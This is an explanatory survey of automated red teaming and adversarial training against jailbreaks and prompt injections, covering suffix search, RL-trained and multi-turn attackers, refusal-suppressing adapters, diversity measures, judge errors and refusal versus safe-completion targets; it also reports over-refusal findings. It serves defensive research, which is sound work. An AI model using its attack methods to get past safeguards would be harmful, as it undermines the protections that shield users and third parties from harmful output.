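# Training language models on automatically discovered jailbreaks: methods, evidence and limits

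## What jailbreaks are and how training on them is meant to work

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. Developers try to find jailbreaks before attackers do. People first searched for them by hand, but since 2022 programs and other language models have taken over much of the search, a practice called automated red teaming. Developers can then train the model to refuse the jailbreaks they find. This is a form of adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs chosen because they make it fail. Developers hope the model will learn to recognise harmful requests even when they are disguised, and so will also resist jailbreaks that nobody has found yet.

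### How a chat model learns to refuse

A language model starts out by learning to predict text. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine those probabilities, to match a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. This stage does little to teach the model to refuse requests. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that internet text contains few instructions paired with answers. A model trained only on such text also reproduces its biases and profanity.

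Developers use supervised fine-tuning to train the model further. This adjusts the model's weights to make the written answer paired with each training prompt more probable. If the data pair harmful requests with refusals, the model becomes more likely to refuse similar requests.

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, raising the probability of the answer marked as better relative to the other. In safety data, the better answer is usually a refusal and the worse one complies. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) uses a dataset of such pairs and a second dataset of harmless requests with helpful answers.

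In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a program or another model gives each one a score, called the reward. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward reflects human raters' judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Safety fine-tuning trains an existing model further on examples of safe behaviour, and can use any of these methods. They all adjust the model's output probabilities on the prompts in the training data. On prompts unlike those, the model's behaviour depends on what it learned from the training prompts. A jailbreak is a prompt to which the safe behaviour did not generalise.

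### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose. Early users of ChatGPT, for example, got past its refusals by posing as researchers who studied the harms of language models. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) sorts prompt-based jailbreaks into seven families by the mechanism they exploit: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, overloading the model's attention, encoding or obscuring the request, setting goals in conflict, and data poisoning. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, distinguish prompt-level attacks from token-level attacks. In a prompt-level attack, a person or a language model rewrites the whole request. In a token-level attack, a program changes or adds individual tokens, often as a suffix that looks like noise to a human reader.

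Jailbreaks also differ in how much they let an attacker do. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how little effort it needs and how easily an attacker could find it. Researchers usually use a cruder measure, the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of harmful requests, for which the model gives a harmful answer. It can count a trivial lapse the same as a dangerous one.

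A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or email, that diverts it from its user's task. Carlini and colleagues say a jailbreak comes from a malicious user, whereas a prompt injection comes from a malicious third party while the user is honest. The third party might, for instance, email someone whose assistant program reads their inbox. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) makes the same distinction, between direct interaction and external data, and notes that one search program can produce both kinds of attack. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attributes the weakness to the lack of any enforced boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. The two attacks call for different training examples, because the model should normally refuse a jailbreak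 but should respond to a prompt injection by ignoring the planted instruction and finishing the user's task.

### The training loop

The method is a loop in which an attacker (a model or program) writes attacks and a defender (the model being attacked) is then trained to resist them. *Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully automatic version.

1. Search for attacks. The attacker writes prompts meant to draw harmful answers from the defender. Yun and colleagues use a small language model as the attacker and train it by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more harmful the defender's answer.
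2. Judge the answers. A judge, which is a classifier or another language model, decides whether each answer is harmful. Here the judge is Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, which estimates the probability that a prompt and its answer are harmful.
3. Train on the failures. Developers pair the successful attacks with safe answers and fine-tune the defender on the pairs. Yun and colleagues have the defender write the safe answers itself, under an added instruction to refuse.
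4. Search again. Attacks that used to work now earn the attacker little, so it has to look elsewhere. Yun and colleagues also return the attacker to its original weights at this point, because an attacker that has specialised in one weakness tends to keep going back to it.

Errors early in the loop carry into later steps. For example, if the judge fails to flag a certain kind of harm, that harm never enters the training data, however often the attacker finds it. Developers also vary the loop. Some stop after a single batch of attacks, some update the attacker and defender in the same run, and some train only a LoRA adapter, a small set of added matrices, while the original weights stay frozen.

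### The objective behind the loop

The loop is a practical approximation to a mathematical goal. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, stated that goal for image classifiers, which tiny changes to a picture can fool:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the model's weights. The attacker may add any change $\delta$ from a permitted set $S$, such as all changes that shift each pixel by at most a fixed amount. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's prediction gets worse, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the loss stays near zero even at the maximum, no permitted attack fools the model on those data.

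Mazeika and colleagues adapted the objective to language models in 2024. In slightly simplified notation, the form that Fu and Wang give is

$$\min_{\theta}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,s)\in D_{\text{harm}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(s\mid x^*)-\log\big(1-p_\theta(h\mid x^*)\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\in D_{\text{use}}}\big[-\log p_\theta(a\mid q)\big]\Big\}$$

$$\text{where}\quad x^*=\arg\max_{x'\in A(x)}\,\log p_\theta(h\mid x').$$

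The symbols have these meanings:

- $\theta$ stands for the defender's weights, and $p_\theta(s\mid x)$ for the probability that a model with those weights answers prompt $x$ with text $s$.
- $D_{\text{harm}}$ is a set of harmful requests. Each entry holds a request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ that the attacker wants and a safe answer $s$, typically a refusal.
- $A(x)$ is the set of allowed attacks on $x$, such as all its rephrasings, or $x$ followed by any suffix of a given length.
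- $x^*$ is the worst allowed attack, the member of $A(x)$ that makes the harmful answer most probable.
- $D_{\text{use}}$ is a set of harmless requests $q$ with good answers $a$.

The first average is the loss under attack. One part of it is large when the safe answer is improbable, and the other is large when the harmful answer is probable. The second average is an ordinary fine-tuning loss that keeps the model useful. Mazeika and colleagues found that they needed this second loss, which, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), prevents the model from answering every prompt with the same generic refusal. The worst attack $x^*$ depends on the weights $\theta$, so it can change whenever they do, which is the reason to search again after training.

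Even a perfect solution to the formula would leave some gaps, because it names one harmful answer per request, while a model can word harmful help in countless ways. *MixAT* (2025) raises this problem, and training on several harmful answers only partly solves it. The formula also averages over all examples with equal weight. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this gives too little emphasis to rare attacks with a very high loss, and proposes giving them more weight.

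### Why a search finds only some attacks

Nobody can compute $x^*$ exactly, but a program can approximate it well for images because pixel values vary smoothly. The program works out which small change to each pixel raises the loss, takes a step that way, returns to the permitted set if it has left it, and repeats. Mądry and colleagues ran this procedure from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggested that the search was getting close to the highest loss that methods of its kind could find.

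Text can't be adjusted smoothly in this way, because there is no halfway point between one token and another. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes of twenty tokens, and searching among them takes a lot of compute. *MixAT* reports that Mazeika and colleagues' method, which refines suffixes throughout training, needs more than 100 GPU-hours for a model of 7 billion parameters. Another approach needs less compute because it perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Smooth search works on embeddings, but most of the points it reaches don't correspond to any text a user could type.

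Carlini and colleagues measured how often the text searches of the time missed inputs that existed. They used brute force on GPT-2, a small early language model, to build test cases in which they knew that some input would produce a particular rare output. Of two leading search programs, ARCA found such an input in 11.1% of the cases and GBDA in 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the figures rose only to 30.6% and 9.5%. The same programs had mostly failed against a safety-trained chat model, and the GPT-2 test showed that those failures were poor evidence of safety. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better search might break such models. GCG, a stronger suffix search, appeared the same year. In tests reported in *MixAT*, it raised the share of harmful requests that an undefended Llama 3 8B answered from 25% to 47.5%.

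The error always runs in one direction. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, write $L(\theta)$ for the true loss under the worst allowed attack and $\hat L(\theta,f)$ for the loss measured with a particular attack method $f$. Whatever $f$ finds is itself an allowed attack, so it can do no more damage than the worst one:

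$$\hat L(\theta,f)\;\le\; L(\theta)$$

Suppose some allowed attack breaks a model on each of ten harmful requests, but the search finds one for only three of them. The measured success rate is 30%, while the true rate is 100%. If training then repairs only those three weaknesses, the same search may find no successful attacks while seven weaknesses remain. Training can also lower $\hat L$ by making weaknesses harder for $f$ to find without removing them. Uesato and colleagues showed that this had happened with several published defences for image classifiers. The accuracy of one defence fell from 75% in its original evaluation to 0% under a stronger search. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially, which had 47% accuracy in the original test, showed no comparable drop.

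Testing a model with several different attacks gives a better estimate of its vulnerability than testing it with one. *MixAT* counts a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds on it. After Zephyr-7B, an open model, was adversarially trained on perturbed embeddings, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one attack succeeded on 70%. That figure is still a lower bound, because a model that resists every attack tested may be vulnerable to others.

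### From image classifiers to models that attack models

Adversarial training had clear but partial success with images. Under their strongest attacks, Mądry and colleagues' best classifier for handwritten digits was still more than 89% accurate, and their classifier for small colour photographs was 46% accurate.

In work on language, people wrote the attacks at first. Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, borrowed a cycle from secure programming contests. They built a classifier to detect offensive messages, asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would classify as safe, retrained it on those messages and repeated the process. Workers could score up to five points by fooling the classifier. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. When workers could reply within a conversation,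 where an innocent sentence may become an insult, the average rose to 2.89.

Dinan and colleagues also tested whether training on attacks improved the classifier more than training on ordinary data. They collected the same number of offensive messages from workers who had no classifier to beat, and trained a second classifier on those. They compared the two using F1, a measure out of 100 that combines how many offensive messages a classifier catches with how well it avoids false alarms. On test attacks from the three rounds, the classifier trained on attacks scored 67.6 and the other scored 41.8. The test attacks came from the same rounds as the training attacks, so the result mostly concerns familiar kinds of attack. Training on attacks also lowered the score on the original test set of Wikipedia comments, from 83.3 before the three rounds to 78.0 after them.

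Human attackers are slow and expensive. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), a large project that used them, released 38,961 attacks. Earlier that year, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a language model write half a million questions for a chatbot built on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model, and used a smaller classifier to detect offensive replies. The chatbot replied offensively to 3.7% of the questions, or 18,444 in total. The automated search was finding something new, since many of the phrases that tended to signal an offensive reply did not appear in an earlier dataset of attacks by people.

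A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because training had converged on questions about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. This is an early case of diversity collapse, in which an attacker drifts during training towards a few tactics that keep working. Perez and colleagues warned that their method would not find every failure, and that a defender has to stop every attempt because an outside attacker needs only one success. They did not retrain the chatbot on what they found, but proposed doing so as future work, which they called "blue teaming". They also suggested training the attacking and defending models jointly.

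## Finding attacks that are useful for training

A developer needs only one working attack to show that a model is vulnerable, but needs thousands to train on. They have to work in different ways, because a thousand copies of one attack add little to the first. Finding so many makes the compute needed for each one important. It also matters how closely they resemble what real users might send.

### What each search method produces

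Gradient-guided search uses the defender's weights to estimate which token changes would make a harmful answer more probable. GCG tries the most promising changes to a suffix, keeps the best and repeats. *AdvPrompter* (Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) measured the readability of such suffixes by their perplexity, which is higher for text that a language model finds less probable. GCG's suffixes against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, had a perplexity above 90,000, compared with about 12 for the readable suffixes from the paper's own method. A simple filter can block text that improbable, so training on it may add little if developers already use one. AutoDAN, a related search method, produces readable text. Both GCG and AutoDAN start a new search for every attack, which took from 20 minutes to several hours.

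AdvPrompter cut that time by training a language model, the attacker, to write the suffixes. Training alternated between search and fine-tuning. The search chose among tokens proposed by the attacker to build suffixes that made harmful answers more probable, and fine-tuning then taught the attacker to write those suffixes. The method needed the defender's output probabilities but not its gradients. After about 16 hours of training on two GPUs, the attacker could write a new suffix in one or two seconds.

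Paulus and colleagues also ran an early test of training on such attacks. They generated 2,000 attacks, paired each with a refusal, and fine-tuned the defender on the pairs using a LoRA adapter. The share of validation requests on which at least one of six attacks succeeded fell from 81.8% to 3.8% for Vicuna-7B and from 93.3% to 1.9% for Mistral-7B. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.3 points. But the near-zero success rates held only for the attacker that had produced the training data. After they trained it further against the hardened models, it succeeded about a third as often as it had against the original models.

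An attacker trained by reinforcement learning, like the one Perez and colleagues used, needs less access because it relies only on the defender's answers and a judge's scores. Other systems prompt an existing language model to act as the attacker instead of training one. Crescendo, for example, starts a harmless conversation and gradually escalates it, building on the defender's replies. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that prompted attackers take 2.6–3.6 seconds per attack, compared with 0.03–0.21 seconds for trained attackers running locally.

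Training an attacker to plan over many turns is harder, because an early message may contribute to a success that comes several turns later. A single reward at the end doesn't identify which messages led to the result. *MJ* (2026) describes a way to assign credit to each turn separately. In *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025), the attacker explores several paths through a conversation during training.

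| Method | Text | Variety | Time per attack | Access to the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided search (GCG) | Noise-like suffix | Narrow set of suffixes | 20 minutes to hours | Weights |
| AdvPrompter | Readable suffix | Low | 1–2 seconds after training | Output probabilities |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning | Readable prompt or conversation | Very low if only success earns a reward | Under a second after training | Usually answers only |
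| Prompted multi-turn agent | Readable conversation | Moderate | A few seconds | Answers only |

The times come from different hardware, so only the large gaps between them mean much.

### Why rewarding success alone produces near-copies

Many recent attackers learn by group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same harmful request, and attack $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Training then makes each attack more or less probable according to its advantage:

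$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is its standard deviation. If 4 attacks out of 16 succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. These advantages are the same whether the four successes use four tactics or one. If role play works slightly more often than other tactics, each update makes it more common, so it supplies more of the next group's successes and becomes more common still. A tactic that the attacker has stopped trying can't earn a reward, so training doesn't bring it back.

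Attacks may also become less varied because the defender learns to block some tactics. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by training one attacker against a defender that kept learning and another against a fixed defender. After 12 updates, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to 89% of its initial value with the learning defender and to 50% with the fixed one. After 24 updates, both figures were between 50% and 56%, so co-training had only delayed the narrowing. Three earlier co-training runs, reported in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), ended at 61–63%. By the last four updates, at least 80% of the attacks on the fixed defender opened with the same four words. The comparison used one run per condition, and the two runs had already diverged before the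 first defender update, so the size of the early gap is uncertain.

An attacker that succeeds often can still be a poor source of training data if many of its attacks are near-copies of each other. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two attackers trained by reinforcement learning, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 simulated prompt-injection tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks and RL-Hammer on 33%. PISmith also produced more training examples, 7,132 compared with 4,282. The study then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on each set and tested it with three attack methods absent from the training. The most effective of these succeeded on 47.5% of 40 test tasks against the model trained on PISmith's attacks, but on only 27.5% against the model trained on RL-Hammer's.

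PISmith's data also gave worse results in two of three further comparisons, but each of those gaps was only one or two tasks. The experiment is good evidence that attacks with a higher success rate don't necessarily make better training data, but weaker evidence that they make worse data.

### Rewarding a change of tactic

Prompting a language model for attacks produces a wide variety, but few of them work. Attacks found through reinforcement learning are effective but vary little. At OpenAI, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) combined prompting with reinforcement learning in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*.

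1. Generate goals. For prompt injections, a language model invents a long list of things the defender should not do. For jailbreaks, it turns existing requests written by human red-teamers into goals. Each goal comes with a criterion for success.
2. Reward each goal separately. A language model judges whether the defender's answer meets the criterion for that goal, and its probability of "yes" becomes the reward. For jailbreaks, Beutel and colleagues average this with a score from OpenAI's general moderation classifier.
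3. Stay near a varied set of examples. The attacker sees a simple example attack for its goal and earns more if its first attempt resembles it. The examples differ from goal to goal, which discourages the attacker from using one attack for everything.
4. Reward a change of tactic. The attacker writes five attacks in a row on one goal, seeing its earlier attempts and whether they worked. From the second attempt on, it earns more the less the new attack resembles the closest earlier one.

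The last step needs a measure of resemblance that ignores the topic, since all five attacks share one. Beutel and colleagues represent each attack by an embedding of its text. They find the directions in which the embeddings of different goals vary and remove them, leaving a part they call style. The reward for attack $p_T$ is then

$$R_{\text{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\;\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\,\phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

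where $p_t$ is an earlier attack, $\phi_{\text{style}}$ is the style part of its embedding and sim is cosine similarity, which equals 1 for two vectors that point the same way. The attacker could raise this reward by padding its attacks with irrelevant text, so another term penalises length. The total reward is the product of all the terms, so a high score on one can't make up for neglecting another.

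The jailbreak results against GPT-4 Turbo show the trade-off. Style diversity is higher when the style parts of the attacks are less alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, with no reinforcement learning | 1% | 0.67 |
| Rewarded for success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
| Goals, per-goal rewards and examples | 89% | 0.31 |
| The same, plus a reward for changing tactic | 79% | 0.48 |

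The per-goal reward contributed less than the design suggests. Only 3% of the full method's jailbreaks met the criterion for their particular goal. The attacker had mostly learned to elicit any answer that the moderation classifier would flag, and the examples increased variety more than the per-goal reward did. For prompt injections, where the per-goal criterion was the only measure of success, the full method succeeded 35% of the time. Results also varied considerably between training runs.

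In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), adding a reward for variety slightly lowered attack success on the kinds of task used in training and raised it on others. With a different target model and settings, the reward made training collapse.

### Helping the attacker find its first successes

A well-trained defender refuses almost every early attack. When every attack in a group earns zero reward, all the advantages are zero too, and the attacker learns nothing. To address this, *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trains the attacker in three stages. The first, the cold start, fine-tunes it on 2,000 attacks with written plans, modelled on a collection of tactics mined from real chats. In the second, the warm-up, the reward ignores the defender's answers. An attack earns a reward if it still pursues the original goal, and a larger one if it also differs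 from the rest of its group. The attacker has to succeed only in the final stage, where it trains against three weakened copies of the defender, starting with the weakest.

On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the finished attacker had an average success rate of 65% across eight models, compared with 52% for the best earlier method in the comparison. Without the cold start, the rate was 56% and the attacks were less varied. The diversity scores were all above 0.95, but they combine word overlap with embedding similarity, as the training reward did, so they partly measure how well the attacker learned to raise its own score. The attacker writes only single prompts, which Guo and colleagues say safety classifiers can easily detect.

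Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models*, make the weakening more gradual. They train one LoRA adapter that suppresses the target's refusals and apply it at decreasing strength:

$$W_k=W_0+\alpha_k\,\Delta W$$

$W_0$ stands for the target's original weights and $\Delta W$ for the adapter's change to them. The strength $\alpha_k$ falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2, and the attacker moves on to the next version when its average score passes a threshold. With steps of 0.5, all three test runs failed once they reached the original model.

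The curriculum helped most when an attacker had a single difficult goal. It then gave a higher average success rate than direct training in all 12 combinations of goal and target, although the rates ranged from under 1% to 61%. When one attacker trained on eight goals together, another method, the propensity bound, did better. It scores a prompt using a weakened model's answers, adjusted for how likely the original model would be to give them. On goals kept out of training, it succeeded 60% of the time against one target and 63% against the other, compared with 44% and 54% for the curriculum. Direct training reached 56% against the second target, slightly more than the curriculum, perhaps because the easier goals prepared the attacker for the harder ones.

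A run cost about $50 for one goal and $200 for several. The method needs the target's weights, which developers testing their own model already have. But separately trained attackers arrived at similar framings, often an expert role in an educational setting, so more runs may only produce more examples of one attack family.

### How measures of variety mislead

The simplest measures count the words or phrases that attacks share. One is self-BLEU, which *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes as the overlap between a text and the texts before it. These measures can miss similarities between attacks that use the same tactic in different words. In the experiment with a fixed defender, Tava found that a word-overlap measure stayed within 4% of its initial value while embedding distances fell by half. Rewarding such measures can also encourage attackers to game them. He and colleagues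 report that RL-Hammer raised its diversity scores by changing capitalization and wording or by adding irrelevant text.

Embedding distance captures more of an attack's meaning, but much of that meaning is the attack's topic. Song and colleagues compared pairs of attacks and found an average similarity of 0.72 when both goal and tactic were the same. The average fell only to 0.65 when the tactic changed, but to 0.35 when the goal changed. A batch that applies one template to fifty topics can therefore look varied. Song and colleagues remove the goal from the embeddings before measuring distance, much as Beutel's group did.

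Averaging the distances can also give a lower score to a batch with more tactics. Suppose 100 attacks are split evenly between two tactics that are 0.8 apart, and attacks that share a tactic are identical. Their mean pairwise distance is about 0.40. If the attacks are instead split evenly among ten tactics, each 0.4 from the others, the mean falls to about 0.36. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how 21 measures respond to the number of groups in a dataset, the balance between them and the distance separating them. Several measures did better on all three than mean pairwise distance, the most common choice. The tests used artificial data and Wikipedia text, so the ranking may differ for attacks.

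A trainer can also have a language model label the tactics and count the distinct ones. By this measure, the attacker that Song and colleagues trained found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful tactics as the strongest alternatives. The count depends on the list of labels, and it treats a tactic that appears once like one that appears hundreds of times. *ASPIRE* (2026), which describes a system for finding prompt injections, therefore reports measures of evenness such as the Gini–Simpson index, $1-\sum_k p_k^2$, where $p_k$ is the share of attacks in category $k$. If 91 attacks use one tactic and nine other tactics appear once each, the count is ten but the index is 0.17, compared with 0.9 for an even split among ten tactics.

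A set of attacks can be evenly spread across families and still contain many near-copies within each family. In one of the runs that Tava analysed, the mix of attack families became more even while the average distance between attacks within a family fell from 0.208 to 0.130.

He and colleagues derive their list of tactics from the attacks rather than fixing it in advance. A language model describes how each successful injection diverts the defender, leaving out task details, and an algorithm condenses the descriptions into a dictionary of recurring tactics. A language model then rates, from 0 to 1, how well the dictionary explains attacks from other sources. For Qwen3-4B, the score for RL-Hammer's dictionary levelled off near 0.20, while an attacker rewarded for successes that its dictionary could not explain reached about 0.60. The score depends on a language model's judgement, and all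 the outside attacks in this test came from one method.

### Checking a batch before training

A batch should contain attacks that work. When Paulus and colleagues counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success, they included cases where the suffix had changed the request into a harmless one. Pairing such a request with a refusal teaches the defender to refuse something harmless. A stricter judge lowered the measured success rates by 10–15%, but changing the judge doesn't settle every case, since Burzyński and colleagues found that different language models agreed on only 78–90% of verdicts.

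Variety is worth measuring only among attacks that pass this check, because failed attempts can differ in many useless ways. For the same reason, Song et al. and He et al. both give diversity rewards only to attacks that succeed.

Which attacks are relevant depends on which users the developer expects. Beutel and colleagues favour short, simple attacks because ordinary people are more likely to come across them. Few people would type a noise-like suffix by chance, but a determined attacker can search for one on an open model and try it on a closed one. Paulus and colleagues found that this sometimes works.

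## Turning discovered attacks into training examples

A successful attack shows developers a response the defender should not have given. To train on the attack, they also have to decide how the defender should have responded, and they need other examples to keep the defender from refusing every similarly worded prompt.

Suppose a search finds a role-play prompt that gets a defender to write a phishing email. Developers can turn the prompt into a training example in six steps.

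1. Confirm that the answer was harmful. One or more judges check that the defender wrote a usable phishing email, and not a vague paragraph about online fraud.
2. Remove near-copies. If the batch contains forty versions of the same role play, developers keep a few.
3. Group the attacks by family. This prompt joins the other role-play attacks.
4. Set some families aside. If developers have reserved role play for testing, the prompt leaves the training set here.
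5. Write the wanted answer. It could be a refusal, or safe advice on recognising phishing.
6. Add benign look-alikes. One might use the same role play to ask for a notice warning staff about phishing, and its answer would be the notice.

### What the judge's mistakes do to the data

Suppose a search makes 10,000 attempts against a well-trained defender and 200 of them truly succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures:

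$$0.90\times 200=180 \qquad\qquad 0.05\times 9{,}800=490$$

The judge therefore labels 670 attempts as successes, of which only 180 (27%) are real. It classifies 95% of all attempts correctly, but failures outnumber successes by 49 to 1, so its low error rate on failures still produces more false successes than real ones.

Adding judges helps, but less if they make the same mistakes. The table uses the error rates above for each judge.

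| Rule for accepting an attack | Accepted | Real | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge flags it | 670 | 180 | 27% |
| Two judges flag it, with independent errors | 187 | 162 | 87% |
| Two judges flag it, and the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 407 | 162 | 40% |
| Two of three judges flag it, with independent errors | 265 | 194 | 73% |

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) uses the two-judge rule, but both of its classifiers come from HarmBench, so they may make the same mistakes. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) take a majority vote of three classifiers that use different instructions.

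Real judges can be worse than the one in the example. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four judges with human verdicts on 596 answers, about 45% of which were harmful. HarmBench's classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. Among the 10,000 attempts above, where only 2% succeed, the same error rates would give about 1,760 flagged attacks, of which 11% would be real. Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. This works only if developers measure precision on a sample of the same data.

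Gao's other three judges were small general-purpose chat models prompted to grade answers. They raised fewer false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Adding one refusal sentence before an otherwise unchanged harmful answer reversed 39% to 88% of their correct verdicts. Judges like these would discard attacks that make a defender apologise and then comply. Gao did not tune their instructions, so better wording might raise the detection rates. A judge with safety training may also refuse to process harmful text, which is why *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) uses an uncensored model as its judge.

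Repeated attempts make false alarms more likely. If a program tries fifty variations of one request and the judge wrongly flags 5% of failed attempts as successes, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm when every attempt fails. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an attack that samples many variations had the highest success rate of those compared, but the lowest after a correction for the judge's precision.

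The damage from a false alarm depends on its cause. If the defender refused a harmful request, training it to refuse that request again wastes compute but does little harm. If the rewriting removed the harmful intent, as in some of Paulus and colleagues' attacks, training on the example teaches the model to refuse harmless requests. Missing a few real successes matters less when the search can easily find more, so a strict judge is often the better choice for training data, unless it always misses the same kind of attack. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) describes a strict judge that replaces a single open-ended verdict with several simpler tasks, and accepts more missed jailbreaks in return for fewer false alarms.

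### Removing near-copies and setting families aside

Near-copies can make up most of a collection. For *STAR-1* (2025), a safety dataset for reasoning models, Wang, Tu and colleagues gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources. They removed requests that shared too many word sequences or distinctive words with another request, or whose embeddings were too similar to another's. This left 40,961 requests, fewer than 8% of the original number.

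Removing duplicate jailbreaks takes more care than removing duplicate plain requests. Song and colleagues found that embeddings mostly reflect topic, so a filter that compares whole prompts could delete one of two different attacks about phishing and keep many copies of the same role play on different topics. Comparing descriptions of the tactics avoids this.

Grouping also lets developers limit how much each group contributes. Wang and colleagues gave each remaining request $x$ a score for removal:

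$$P_{\text{discard}}(x)=p_s(x)\,p_c(x)$$

Here $p_s$ is the share of the dataset that comes from the same source as $x$, and $p_c$ is the share in the same harm category as $x$. The score is zero if either share is below average. They repeatedly removed the request with the highest score and recalculated the scores until 1,000 requests were left. Developers could use the same method to balance attack families.

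Test data should differ from training data in tactic as well as in topic. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) trains on jailbroken versions of 100 HarmBench requests and tests on 100 different requests in the same format. That split measures how well the training carries over to new requests, but gives little evidence about new tactics. To measure how well it carries over to new tactics, developers have to hold out whole attack families and remove near-copies of the held-out attacks from the training set.

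### Choosing the answer to train on

A flat refusal is the simplest response to train a model to give. Developers can use the same sentence for every attack, and it contains nothing harmful. But it gives the user no help, and Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that training on refusals makes a model rely too much on how malicious a request sounds. They asked OpenAI's o3 model for the same information about igniting pyrotechnics in two different ways. It refused the more openly suspicious version and fully answered the other.

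Some developers add a reason to the refusal. For *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), GPT-4o explained in every training example why a harmful request deserved a refusal or why a harmless one was safe to answer. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, apply a written policy to each request, then trained other models on both the reasoning and the answer. For three reasoning models, leaving out the reasoning lowered the average share of safe answers by 18.5 percentage points. Ordinary chat models improved more without the reasoning, gaining 14.3 points instead of 10.7. The best training target therefore seems to depend on whether the defender normally reasons before answering.

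A third choice is partial help, which means giving whatever part of the answer is safe, such as an overview without operational detail. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to choose between a full answer, a limited one, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. They compared it with a model that had the same architecture and amount of safety training but learned to refuse. Human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The reviewers found the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. Automated grading showed a small loss of safety on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. The prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use, so the experiment doesn't show how well partial help resists an automated attacker.

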